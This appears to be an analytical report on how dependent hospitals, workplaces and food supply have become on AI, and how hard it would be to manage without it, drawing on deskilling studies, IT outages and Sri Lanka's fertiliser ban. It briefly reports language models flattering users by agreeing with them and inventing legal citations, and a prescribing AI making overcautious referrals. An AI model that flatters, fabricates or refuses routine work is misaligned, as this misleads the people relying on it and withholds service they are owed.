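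Many people won't work without AI unless someone makes them. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's programming study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once they could no longer use it.

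Some learners still do well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for competitions, from 2018 to 2025. It looked in their practice records for a pattern associated with AI use. Users who showed more of this pattern generally improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for one of two elite contests. Among people who reached the university contest after AI had become common, those who shifted further towards the pattern tended to perform better without AI. The study's explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI select people who use it to practise better over people who use it instead of practising. This is plausible, but it means the successful users are a selected group, so their results are weak evidence about the average trainee.

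Employers may not notice that their trainees are learning less, because a junior programmer with AI can produce the same code as a colleague who understands it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now collected on AI use mostly show people using skills they already have, and show much less about whether beginners are acquiring any. The paper says that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale, but that nobody is in a position to see it if it is. A firm's output could rise for a decade while its juniors learned little, and the firm would discover the shortage of skilled staff when its senior people retired. The shortage would come sooner if the firm had stopped hiring juniors.

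### How long it takes to get a skill back

None of these studies found people who had lost a skill through AI and then tracked whether they regained it. Liu and colleagues measured the deficit over three problems, and Shen and Tamkin tested their programmers within about an hour. Budzyń and colleagues stopped after three months, while the centres were still using AI. Only Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors after taking the AI away for good, and they found no deficit. Their doctors may never have lost any skill, or they may have lost it and quickly regained it, because nobody tested them without AI during the middle period.

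Older research on forgetting in general is moderately encouraging. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and found that relearning them took less time than learning them had. Psychologists have since found such savings for many kinds of learning. So a claims clerk who has been away for three years would probably need less training than a new recruit, as assumed in the claims office example. But memorising syllables is very different from learning insurance law, and the ratio of retraining time to original training time in a given profession could be quite different.

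Some skills also last longer than others. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled many studies of people who had gone without practice and found that physical skills held up better than mental ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, and it compared the pilots with the expected standard because nobody had recorded how well they flew before they got used to automation.

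If this pattern holds for other jobs, dependence on AI is worrying, because AI mainly takes over thinking. A surgeon who lets AI choose the operation may keep her manual skill long after she has become unsure which operation to choose. She might not notice the loss, because the manual skill she sees every day would still be fine.

Someone who never acquired a skill can't regain it, but they can still learn it. The programmers who did badly in the quiz could presumably have learned the library the following week without AI, though a whole profession would need far longer.

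Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without. Such a trial could also measure recovery if researchers kept testing the doctors every month after the AI was removed. It would need to run for years to provide any evidence about the kind of dependence that worries people.

### Checking work that one can't do

People who have lost a skill are usually left with checking the AI's work. This is Bainbridge's problem again, because they have to recognise the few cases that a good system gets wrong without having practised on the rest.

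People often accept wrong output even when they have the skill to reject it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Any lawyer can look up a case, so these lawyers lacked diligence more than ability. The paper attributes overreliance to fluent and confident wording, which readers easily mistake for accuracy, and to the tendency of language models to agree with their users. It also found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of 1,339 incidents in a public database of AI failures over the past decade. That is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the database contains only reported incidents and language models classified them.

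Skill does help people resist bad AI suggestions, but even experts are often misled. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right only about 20 per cent of the time and the very experienced ones about 45 per cent.

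The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they would most need to check an AI's code. People who learn a trade mainly by supervising AI may therefore be weakest in the skill they need to supervise it.

Better AI doesn't necessarily make up for lost skills. Suppose an insurer's AI makes 20 serious mistakes in every 1,000 claims, and experienced checkers catch 80 per cent of them, so four get through. Some years later, the AI makes only ten, but the experienced checkers have retired. Their successors, who have never settled a claim themselves, catch 40 per cent, so six get through. The AI would have to make fewer than seven mistakes per 1,000 claims for fewer to get through than before.

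Once AI is reliable enough at a task, a company can dismiss its checkers without putting its customers at greater risk. Hardly anyone minds that calculators have made people slow at mental arithmetic, and the paper on overreliance describes such losses as less of a concern because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. It describes language models as a greater concern because they can weaken critical thinking in general, including the ability to judge when to trust them. As AI improves, more tasks will probably become like arithmetic. But calculators are cheap and no supplier can switch them all off, whereas an insurer that depended on one company's AI would still need a fallback in case it lost access, even if the AI rarely made mistakes.

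## Could hospitals and clinics manage without AI?

A hospital that lost its AI tomorrow could manage if its clinicians still did the work alongside the AI, or had done it recently enough to take it over again. In 2026 this is true of most hospital work that involves AI, but it is becoming less true in a few areas, such as cancer screening and repeat prescriptions.

### Who still does the work

Doctors mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 72 per cent said they use AI themselves, compared with 38 per cent in 2023. The association announced the 2026 figure as 81 per cent, but eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026), which reports the 72 per cent figure, explains that 81 per cent is the share who said their organisation uses AI. According to O'Reilly's *More than 80%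 of physicians use AI professionally* (2026), 39 per cent use it to summarise research and standards of care, 28 per cent to help with visit notes and other records, and 17 per cent to assist with diagnosis.

Many of the notes come from AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to review, edit and sign, as *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes. *Beyond human ears* reports that more than 7,000 physicians in one large health system used scribes in 2.5 million consultations over 14 months. It also cites a study of 45 clinicians in which scribes saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. At that rate, a doctor who lost her scribe would spend about 52 more minutes writing on a day with 20 appointments. That would be unpleasant but possible, unless the clinic had filled the saved time with more patients.

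The doctor was also in the room, so she can correct the note from memory, and she often has to. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, found that 14 per cent used AI scribes and that about a third of those users said errors occurred often or always.

Triage AI sorts patients or scans by urgency. For example, some hospitals use software to look for signs of a stroke in head scans and alert a specialist immediately, though a radiologist still reads the scan. Without the software, the patient may wait longer, but staff don't have to learn anything new. Other programs predict which patients will deteriorate or return to hospital. Healthcare Dive reported that 71 per cent of American acute care hospitals had predictive AI built into their patient records in 2024. The share was 86 per cent among hospitals in larger health systems and 37 per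 cent among independent hospitals, so fewer of the independent ones, which have less outside support, would have to manage without a tool they already use. Generative AI, which can write text, was less common. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5 per cent of hospitals had it in their records system in 2024, and another 24.7 per cent planned to add it within a year.

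Radiologists usually still read every scan themselves, but breast screening shows how this can change. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, which Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, an AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and only those with the highest risk got two readers. The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found at least as many cancers, which is a good reason to adopt the system. But if a screening programme also cut its radiologists by 44 per cent, those who remained would each have almost 80 per cent more work if they had to return to reading every mammogram twice. Some AI already works without a clinician interpreting the image, such as a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018.

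The gap between what AI can do and its everyday use is widest in diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its system MAI-DxO, which asks for information about a patient, orders tests, and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the right diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from a medical journal. Physicians were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

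The drop from 83 per cent to 36 exaggerates what a hospital would lose if it got used to AI and then had to give it up. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists, who might discuss them as a team. The cases were also simulations, and the study did not test whether patients got better. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that in another study, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, an OpenAI model again did better than doctors, this time on real emergency cases. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel talk to its system while physicians assess them independently. If that goes well, hospitals will have to decide whether to keep paying for the independent assessment.

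### How Utah reduces the doctor's part

Utah has begun to make such decisions for prescriptions. It lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules, and the tests are designed to reduce physicians' involvement step by step.

Nolla Health may use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a monthly sample of 10 per cent of cases, and every case that involves a side effect or that the AI referred to a doctor. To move up a stage, the company needs the state's written approval,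 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

For every 1,000 prescriptions, physicians would do 2,000 reviews in the first stage, 1,000 in the second, and little more than 100 in the third. A company that had hired only enough physicians for the third stage would need almost twenty times as much of their time to return to the first. The safety targets also provide less assurance than they seem to. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one of every 500 prescriptions, a physician who checked 100 prescriptions a month at random would take five months on average to find one, unless a patient reported a side effect first.

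This hardly matters for acne, since a patient who loses the service can wait for a dermatologist. The contract also makes it fairly easy for the state to stop. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the exemption to twelve months unless the parties extend it, and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm that its AI causes.

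A pilot by another company, Doctronic, covers more serious conditions. Its AI renews clinicians' existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. After about three months, a status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that a practitioner still had to authorise every request, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and there was no robust evidence of benefits yet.

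Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second physician agreed with the AI about two thirds of the time. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, although the state has started an independent review. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, and physicians considered nearly a third of these referrals overly cautious. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called for its immediate suspension.

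Later in the pilot, the AI will decide alone and physicians will check only a sample of its decisions. A Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026). This makes clear who is liable, but it could mislead a health official counting the patients whose medicines are managed by a doctor. The official would see a physician's name on every prescription and might wrongly assume that doctors could take over if the AI were unavailable.

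### What happened when hospital computers failed

No hospital system has yet had to give up AI it depended on. The closest evidence comes from failures of ordinary hospital computer systems, three of them caused by ransomware attacks.

| Failure | What stopped | How long it lasted | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's public health service, May 2021 | Almost all of its computer systems | About four months until full recovery | Appointments fell by 80 per cent in some areas |
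| Change Healthcare, United States, February 2024 | Insurance claims, payments and some prescription services | About two weeks for most pharmacy services, nine months for the last claims services | 74 per cent of hospitals in a survey reported effects on patient care |
| Synnovis, London, June 2024 | Most blood testing for two large hospital trusts and nearby clinics | Several months | The trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures |
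| CrowdStrike, worldwide, July 2024 | Windows computers that received a faulty security update | Hours for most hospital services, over two days for some | At least 759 American hospitals lost some network services |

In Ireland, staff wrote notes by hand and carried test results around the hospital. They asked patients to bring their own paperwork, since nobody could look up their records. Emergency departments stayed open, but hospitals cancelled much of their planned care. The attackers handed over the decryption key for free after six days, but the health service took until September to restore everything. It had to clean and restart thousands of machines in a safe order, and staff had to enter months of paper records into the computers.

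Synnovis's laboratories could still analyse some blood, but they couldn't send the results electronically, so staff printed them and delivered them by hand. Hospitals couldn't match patients' blood types as quickly as usual, so they gave more patients type O blood, which is safe for nearly everyone. This contributed to a national shortage. A fallback like this can work well for a week and then run out. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

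The attack on Change Healthcare cut off doctors' payments, though it left their tools and skills intact. The company handled claims for a large part of American health care, and a third of the hospitals that the American Hospital Association surveyed said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. A small clinic can close if it can't pay its doctors, even if they are competent.

Single deaths are hard to attribute to a computer failure, so the best evidence of harm comes from comparing many patients. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied how ransomware attacks on American hospitals affected older patients insured by Medicare. About four in 100 of those already in hospital when an attack began died there, compared with about three in 100 normally. The estimate rests on few deaths, but an increase of roughly a third is alarming given that the patients' clinicians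 still had all their skills.

When ransomware hit the Scripps hospitals in San Diego in 2021, neighbouring hospitals helped, but this left their own patients somewhat worse off. Christian Dameff and colleagues tracked two nearby emergency departments that the attack had not hit. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 per cent, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. If many hospitals relied on the same AI model and it failed, there might be no unaffected hospital nearby to take the ambulances.

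### Would losing AI be easier or harder?

In some respects these failures were worse than a loss of AI would be. They took away records, test results and sometimes telephones, whereas a hospital that lost only its diagnostic AI would still have its scans and patient histories. They also came without warning. If a regulator withdrew an AI system for poor performance, it could give hospitals a year to hire and retrain staff, and could start with the departments where mistakes do least harm. AI could still be lost suddenly, for instance if a supplier went bankrupt, or if attackers took down the AI and the records together, since the two are increasingly part of the same software.

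But the Irish doctors could work on paper because they knew how to practise medicine, and many of them had trained on paper. After fifteen years of letting AI choose drug doses, a ward might have no one confident about choosing them. The outages also lasted months at most, and hospitals coped by postponing whatever could wait, expecting to catch up later. If the AI never came back, the postponed operations would become a permanent waiting list unless the hospital found more staff.

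For most hospitals in 2026, losing only AI would probably be much milder than what happened in Ireland. Doctors would write their own notes and read scans in the order they arrived. In ten or fifteen years the loss could be considerably worse, depending on how many clinicians hospitals keep and which skills they still practise.

### When a specialty stops training people

Clinicians take so long to train that a shortage could last longer than any notice a regulator gave. An American radiologist needs four years of medical school and at least five more years of training. In Britain, becoming a consultant radiologist takes about twelve years from the start of medical school, with the last five spent in radiology.

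Imagine a country with 1,000 specialists in some field. Each year 40 retire and 40 trainees begin a five-year programme. Then AI becomes good at the work, and the country cuts its intake to ten a year. The number of specialists holds steady for five years, because earlier trainees are still qualifying, and then falls by 30 a year. Fifteen years after the cut, 700 specialists remain, and the government decides it needs 1,000 again. The next five groups to qualify are still small, so the number falls to 550 before any of the additional trainees finish.

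If the government restored the old intake of 40 a year, it would only replace the specialists who retire, and their number would stay at 550. If it took 80 a year, the number would reach 1,000 about sixteen years after the decision. But the 550 specialists would have to teach 400 trainees at once while also treating patients, whereas the original 1,000 taught only 200. A country could shorten this by bringing people out of retirement, retraining doctors from related fields or, if other countries hadn't made the same cuts, recruiting abroad.

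Radiology is the best test of whether this happens, because people predicted it there early and loudly. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists immediately, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In a survey of Canadian medical students by Bo Gong and colleagues, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said they would not consider it because of anxiety about AI.

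Training programmes did not follow Hinton's advice. In 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions, 4 per cent more than the year before, and radiologists were among the best-paid doctors in the country. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain had 29 per cent fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024, and expected the shortfall to reach 39 per cent by 2029. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

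AI has not replaced radiologists, although radiology was the specialty where this first step towards a hard-to-reverse state seemed most likely. Doctors ordered more scans as scanning became faster and more useful, most AI products could detect only a few conditions each, and radiologists also do other work, such as advising colleagues and performing procedures. This is evidence against assuming that a profession will shrink as soon as AI can do part of its work. It is weaker evidence about the next ten years, because the AI involved was much more limited than today's.

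A country could also come to depend on AI without losing any radiologists. If the number of scans doubled while the number of radiologists grew by a fifth, there would be two thirds more scans per radiologist, and AI would have to handle the extra. Staffing figures would look healthy, but the radiologists couldn't read all the scans if the AI stopped. Britain's shortage makes this quite likely, because hospitals with too few radiologists have the most reason to buy AI and the fewest people to spare for teaching.

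O'Reilly reports that 70 per cent of doctors in the AMA survey were very or somewhat concerned that today's students and trainees would lose skills. A residency programme can fill all its places and still produce radiologists who have rarely read a scan without AI. Without AI, these radiologists may do worse than the experienced doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study did.

### Where there was no doctor to begin with

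Without AI, many people would have no clinician to do the work instead. Several African countries have fewer than one radiologist per million inhabitants, so a clinic may have an X-ray machine but nobody qualified to interpret the images. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. A clinic with no qualified reader that adopts the software gains a service it never had, without anyone there losing a skill or a job.

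Such a clinic depends on AI almost from the first day, since patients with untreated tuberculosis may die if the software stops. This seems a poor reason to refuse the software, because without it the same patients would have gone undiagnosed, and those it has already helped to cure will stay cured. The clinic is better off depending on the software than it was without it, but it could still lose the software if whoever pays for it stops. Many clinics suddenly lost outside funding when the United States suspended most of its foreign aid in early 2025.

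The harder problem is AI's effect on plans to train people. Suppose a health ministry had intended to train 20 radiologists over ten years but drops the plan because the software works well. If the software then disappears, the country is back where it started, with 20 fewer radiologists than it would have had. If the ministry never had the money to train them, it has lost nothing by using AI and may have saved enough on tuberculosis to train some.

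AI can also improve clinicians' own skills. In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested an assistant that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them about likely mistakes. In a study of almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. Over time their decisions also triggered fewer warnings, apparently because they had learned from earlier ones. They still examined the patients and made the decisions themselves, so unlike a village whose only medical advice comes from a chatbot, those clinics could carry on without the assistant, though with more mistakes.

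## Could the food supply run without AI?

In 2026, farms and food companies could still produce and deliver food without AI, although they would waste more of it and some shelves would be empty. They could not manage for long without computers, and losing fertiliser would be worse. Nobody has yet had to remove AI from the food supply, so the best evidence comes from failures of these older technologies.

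### From field to shop

Much of what people call farm AI is ordinary automation. Satellite guidance, for example, steers a tractor along a line calculated from GPS signals, which requires geometry but no machine learning.

| Step | AI | Ordinary software and machines | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting and spraying | Cameras on some sprayers that tell weeds from crops | Satellite guidance, automatic shut-off of seed rows | Choosing crops and dates, turning at field edges |
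| Milking | Cameras on some farms that spot lame cows | Robots that attach the milking cups | Treating sick cows, milking most herds |
| Crop advice | Chatbots, some weather forecasts | Soil tests, yield maps | Agronomists, seed dealers, neighbours |
| Processing | Some sorting of fruit and vegetables | Conveyors, labelling, tracing | Much of the cutting and packing of meat |
| Forecasting and ordering | Sales forecasts at many large chains | Stock records, orders, invoices | Correcting orders, driving, filling shelves |

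AI matters most in advice and ordering. In 2025 the Indian government sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to help them decide when to sow. Without the AI forecasts, the farmers would go back to conventional forecasts and their own judgement, which they used in 2024.

A supermarket's forecasting program predicts sales of each product in each shop and often places the order too. If it stopped, a manager could order whatever sold in the same week last year, but would throw away more fresh food, such as strawberries. However, the software company Blue Yonder says its system allowed the British chain Morrisons to cut the stock in its shops by two to three days' worth. Holding less stock saves money, but shelves empty sooner when deliveries stop.

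Milking robots involve little AI, yet farmers depend on them heavily. Suppose a farmer has 120 cows, two robots and no other milking equipment. At ten minutes a cow, one person would need 20 hours to milk the herd once by hand, and cows need milking at least once or twice a day. Farmers can also depend on the robots' data. A Swiss farmer whose computer was hit by ransomware could still milk, but could no longer see the data on a pregnant cow. The calf died in the womb, and the cow had to be put down.

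### Two days without satellite guidance

The strongest solar storm in 20 years began on 10 May 2024, while many farmers in the American Midwest were planting maize. GPS positions in central states were wrong by up to 70 metres, according to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers*. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, and signals stayed unstable for up to two days.

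Forecasters warned airlines and power companies about the Gannon solar storm but didn't realise that farmers were at risk, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026). Many farmers thought their machines had broken until they talked to friends. During the last comparable storm, in 2003, less than a tenth of industrial farm equipment relied on GPS. By 2024, US farmers were using automated guidance on 72 per cent of planted land, according to a survey cited in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025).

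Many farmers kept planting by steering manually. Others had to wait because their planters were no longer built for manual steering. Older planters have arms that scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. GPS made these markers unnecessary, so manufacturers could leave them off and build wider planters. One Minnesota farmer told MPR News that her John Deere had no switch for planting manually. Guidance also shuts off individual rows where the ground already has seed, which no driver could do by hand.

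Waiting was expensive because maize planted late yields less. *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (Griffin, 2024) puts the yield of an acre planted on 10 May at 95 per cent of its maximum, and that of one planted on 31 May at 85 per cent. If the maximum is 200 bushels and a bushel sells for $4.50, the delay costs $90 an acre. A 12-row planter covers 20 acres an hour, so a farmer who missed a ten-hour day and could only make it up three weeks later would lose $18,000.

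Griffin and colleagues estimate that the Midwest as a whole lost between $70 million and $1.7 billion. The range is wide because nobody knows how many farms stopped planting, or for how long. Spread across all the country's maize land, the loss was negligible, and shoppers had no reason to notice it.

In 2010 Griffin estimated the cost of a GPS outage by adding up what farmers had gained from GPS guidance and assuming they would lose the same amount without it. Griffin and colleagues now reject this method. Farmers have since organised their machinery and work around guidance, so losing it would leave them less efficient than they were before they adopted it. The same is probably true of AI, so a company may lose much more by giving it up than it gained by adopting it.

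Two years after the storm, experts told MPR News that there had been no widespread upgrades to prevent a repeat. AI may eventually help. Griffin notes that developers are working on autonomous machines that steer by cameras and AI instead of GPS. Farmers who bought them would be safer from solar storms but would depend on AI.

### When food companies lost their computers

Cyberattacks have shown how food companies cope without their ordinary computer systems. On 30 May 2021, ransomware hit JBS, the world's largest meat company, which closed all its US beef plants. These plants handled roughly a fifth of the country's beef. JBS had intact backups and also paid the attackers $11 million. Nearly all its plants were running again within four days, and the company said it had lost less than a day's production.

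United Natural Foods, a wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and thousands of other American grocery shops, took longer to recover. It found intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and shut its systems down. Staff processed some orders manually, and some shops bought from other wholesalers, but shelves emptied in places. The company needed about three weeks to restore its ordering and invoicing systems, and estimated it had lost $350 million to $400 million in sales.

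In Britain, Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for 46 days after a cyberattack in April 2025. Its food halls stayed open with gaps on the shelves, and manual stock handling led to more waste. The Co-op, attacked soon afterwards, shut down part of its own network and had trouble supplying its shops for about two weeks. It gave priority to remote places, including Scottish islands where it runs the main supermarket and shoppers might have needed a ferry to reach another chain.

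In each case the companies still had food, lorries and workers, but lacked the information to get the right goods to the right place. Losing only AI would be easier to cope with, because companies would still have their stock records and could order by simple rules. Customers could also buy from competitors, unless the competitors relied on the same AI.

### What farmers stop learning

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone described in 2007 how cotton farmers in Warangal, a district in southern India, had stopped learning which seeds suited their land. They bought new hybrid seed each year because seed saved from hybrids doesn't breed true. Shops sold a confusing range of brands and replaced them quickly. Because harvests also varied with the weather and pests, a farmer could rarely tell whether a good crop was due to the seed, and by the time she could, shops might have stopped selling that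 brand. Farmers therefore copied their neighbours, and whole villages took up a brand one year and dropped it soon after. Stone called this agricultural deskilling. It began before genetically modified cotton arrived, but the new seeds made the market change even faster.

The farmers were no worse off at first. Stone later found that cotton yields in his sample rose by 18 per cent as farmers adopted modified seed, and that they sprayed insecticide about half as often. Then a major pest, the pink bollworm, became resistant to the cotton's toxin across much of India. Farmers had to pay attention to pests again, after years of relying largely on the seed to control them.

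AI advice could have a similar effect if an app told farmers what to spray and its supplier changed the model every season. But farmers can ask a chatbot for the reasons behind its advice, and some may learn more from it than they did from a dealer.

Even a farmer who has kept her skills may be unable to use them on a machine she can't repair. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere, the maker of John Deere tractors, alleging that it gave only its dealers the software needed for some repairs. A farmer who has to wait for a dealer during harvest can lose part of the crop. Deere began selling farmers a more capable repair tool later that year. Manufacturers can also lock machines remotely, as happened in 2022 to farm machinery that Russian troops had stolen from a Deere dealership in Ukraine. That was a good use of the power, but it shows that buying a tractor doesn't give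 a farmer full control over it.

Data also makes it harder to leave a supplier. Griffin explains that farmers use maps of past yields to test new methods and to negotiate rents with landowners. If a supplier holds ten years of these maps in a form that other systems can't easily read, a farmer who switches may have to start the record again.

### Sri Lanka gives up fertiliser

Sri Lanka's ban on chemical fertiliser and pesticides shows what can happen when a country abruptly stops using something its farms depend on. President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced the ban on 22 April 2021, and it became law two weeks later. The country imported more than 95 per cent of its fertiliser. As recently as September 2020, its agriculture minister had been planning a gradual shift over three years.

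The official reason for the ban was health, especially a kidney disease of unknown cause that some people blamed on farm chemicals. Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* and found nothing that justified a nationwide ban. The main motive was probably to save foreign currency, since the country was spending about $400 million a year on fertiliser. Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu gave this explanation in August 2021, in *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems*, and warned that the ban would reduce harvests and exports and increase food imports, all of which happened.

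Farmers tried to replace the fertiliser. The share of rice farmers using organic fertiliser rose from 13 to 89 per cent, according to a survey cited by Drechsel and colleagues. But 100 kilograms of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, contains as much nitrogen as about 2.4 tonnes of good compost, and 95 per cent of the farmers who started composting couldn't make the recommended minimum. Some farmers found glass in the fertiliser the government supplied. The government also ordered 99,000 tonnes of seaweed compost from China, then rejected the shipment because of harmful microbes.

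The main obstacle was that Sri Lanka didn't have enough plant waste and manure, not that farmers lacked knowledge. Drechsel and colleagues calculate that even several years of investment wouldn't have produced enough nitrogen for the rice crop alone. In a 2018 survey described in Harrison-Broninski's *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka's financial crisis?*, 74 per cent of farmers said they knew organic farming well or very well. Two tea growers who already farmed organically told Harrison-Broninski that the ban hadn't hurt them, but they didn't have to compete with the rest of the country for manure.

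Fertiliser imports fell by more than 99 per cent within four months. Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2026) report in *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* that rice yields in the main season (September to March) fell by about 25 per cent after allowing for weather. Rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 in 2021, with more than 90 per cent arriving in the last two months of the year, according to Global Press Journal. The price of ordinary white rice rose by 140 per cent between September 2021 and July 2022.

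After months of protests, the government lifted the ban on 24 November 2021. By then farmers had sown much of the main rice crop, and they still couldn't get enough fertiliser. The country was so short of foreign currency that importers couldn't provide the bank guarantees sellers required, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine soon pushed world fertiliser prices to record levels. Supplies improved only slowly in 2023, after the International Monetary Fund approved a $3 billion loan. The *GIEWS Country Brief* (2023) from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations still forecast that year's rice harvest to be 14 per cent below average, mainly because fertiliser remained scarce and expensive.

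### Was it the ban or the currency crisis?

By mid-2022, about 6.3 million Sri Lankans lacked reliable access to enough food, according to FAO's *Food insecurity in Sri Lanka likely to worsen amid poor agricultural production*. The government had been running out of foreign currency before the ban, because the pandemic had stopped tourism and government debts were falling due. Many commentators abroad blamed the ban for the country's economic collapse, but the agricultural economist Jeevika Weerahewa told Harrison-Broninski that "even without the ban, we would have faced this economic crisis".

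The ban was probably the main cause of the poor harvest in early 2022. Farmers had planted about as much rice as in the previous year and the weather at planting was good, but they lacked fertiliser. Some of the damage may have come from the loss of pesticides, which researchers have studied much less. The currency crisis better explains why the shortage continued after the government lifted the ban. It might also have reduced fertiliser imports somewhat in 2021 without a ban.

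Both causes contributed to the rise in food prices. Sri Lanka grows no wheat, so the ban can't have reduced its supply of wheat flour. Yet the price of flour more than tripled between September 2021 and August 2022, rising even more steeply than the price of rice. FAO attributes this to the weak currency, reduced imports and rising world prices. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the rise in rice prices was due to the ban, since Sri Lanka grows most of its own rice and people who can't afford one food buy more of the other.

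Ghose and colleagues used an economic model to isolate the effect of the ban, and estimate that it hurt people as much as a 7.3 per cent fall in income would have. Farmers lost about 19.5 per cent, while workers who could move to other industries lost only 0.7 per cent. An earlier version, *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (2023), put the average loss at 1.5 per cent, so these figures depend heavily on the model. In the newer version, described in the researchers' slides, *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs* (2026), lost exports cancelled nearly half of what the country saved on imports.

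The same model suggests that a partial loss would be much milder. When Ghose and colleagues cut the fertiliser supply by 36 per cent, to represent disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, rice yields fell by only 4.7 per cent. A country that wanted to stop depending on AI might likewise do far less harm by withdrawing it gradually. The comparison is imperfect, because crops need nitrogen, whereas people can make most of the decisions that AI now makes on farms, perhaps more slowly or less well.

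### How long food would last

People have to eat every day, so food deliveries can't be delayed for six months the way an insurance payment can. Supermarkets hold only a few days' supply of many fresh foods. World cereal stocks would last about four months, and China holds around half of them. A farmer who misses the planting season may have to wait a year to try again, however much money or labour arrives later.

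Farms also feed far more people than they could with the methods of 1900. Chemical fertiliser supports about 48 per cent of the world's population, according to an estimate cited in the slides by Ghose and colleagues. A general return to older farming would therefore cause famine unless people found other ways to produce food or used it more efficiently.

A catastrophe that disabled industry worldwide and left farmers with no new fertiliser, pesticides or fuel would be much worse than the loss of AI. In 2024 Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that in such a catastrophe, yields of four staple crops would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, while existing stocks lasted, and by 35 to 48 per cent after that. Some regions in Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75 per cent. Most African countries would lose less, because their farmers already use little fertiliser and machinery.

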